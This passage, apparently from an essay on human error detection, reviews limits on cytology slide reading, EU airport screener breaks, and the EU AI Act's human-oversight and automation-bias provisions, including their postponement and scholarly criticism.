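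All of these participants judged short hypothetical cases, without the testimony and argument of a long trial. A useful next experiment would be to tell some participants how many normal scans the radiologist had read since the last abnormal one.

### Limits on volume, hours and awareness

Some rules already account for the limits of human detection. They restrict how much or how long people review, or require them to know about their own bias. None of the provisions below sets how common targets must be in a reviewer's ordinary work.

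US federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 cytology slides in 24 hours, and laboratories may not treat this maximum as a target. According to the text on OMB.report, a site that republishes federal filings, a supervisor must also set an individual limit for each person who does the first reading. The supervisor bases it partly on a review of 10% of the cases that the person called negative, and reassesses it at least every six months. These requirements imply that people differ in how many slides they can read reliably, and that someone has to look for their misses.

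The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed lowering the limit to 80 gynecologic slides over at least eight hours, which allows an average of six minutes a slide. Machine assistance has raised limits. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first computer-assisted system, approved in 2003, and 170 with a later one. At 200 slides in eight hours, each gets less than two and a half minutes. That may be enough if the machine leaves only part of each slide to read, but the higher limit lets laboratories use the time saved to read more slides instead of reading more carefully.

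Re-examining a random 10% of negative slides can find only about 10% of the misses, so it is more useful for measuring performance than for catching errors. An earlier proposal for New York (Wadsworth Center, 2016) required the re-examined slides to include some from patients at increased risk of cervical cancer, as the federal rules do. This should make disease more common among the slides the second person sees, without changing what the first person sees.

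Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners in the European Union who check cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes without a break, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The limit applies when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. It doesn't cap the number of bags in those 20 minutes, although the small airport study described earlier found a decline over time only when bags came quickly.

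The EU's AI Act takes a third approach. Its *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. It does not limit how many hours those people work or how much they review. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

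These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and asylum, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Most systems in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

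Awareness of automation bias is also poorly suited to countering the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer can distrust the AI completely and still adopt a strict criterion for flagging errors because they are rare. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and objects that the duty to enable awareness falls on the company that provides the AI, although the workplace also contributes to the bias. Enforcement would be difficult too, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the AI often requires knowing the right decision.

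The organisation that uses the AI has a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer could argue that "support" includes enough time to read, but the article doesn't specify how much.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The standards could also require organisations to estimate how many errors reach their reviewers and what share the reviewers catch. A court would then have some basis for judging whether the person who signed had a fair chance of catching the errors.
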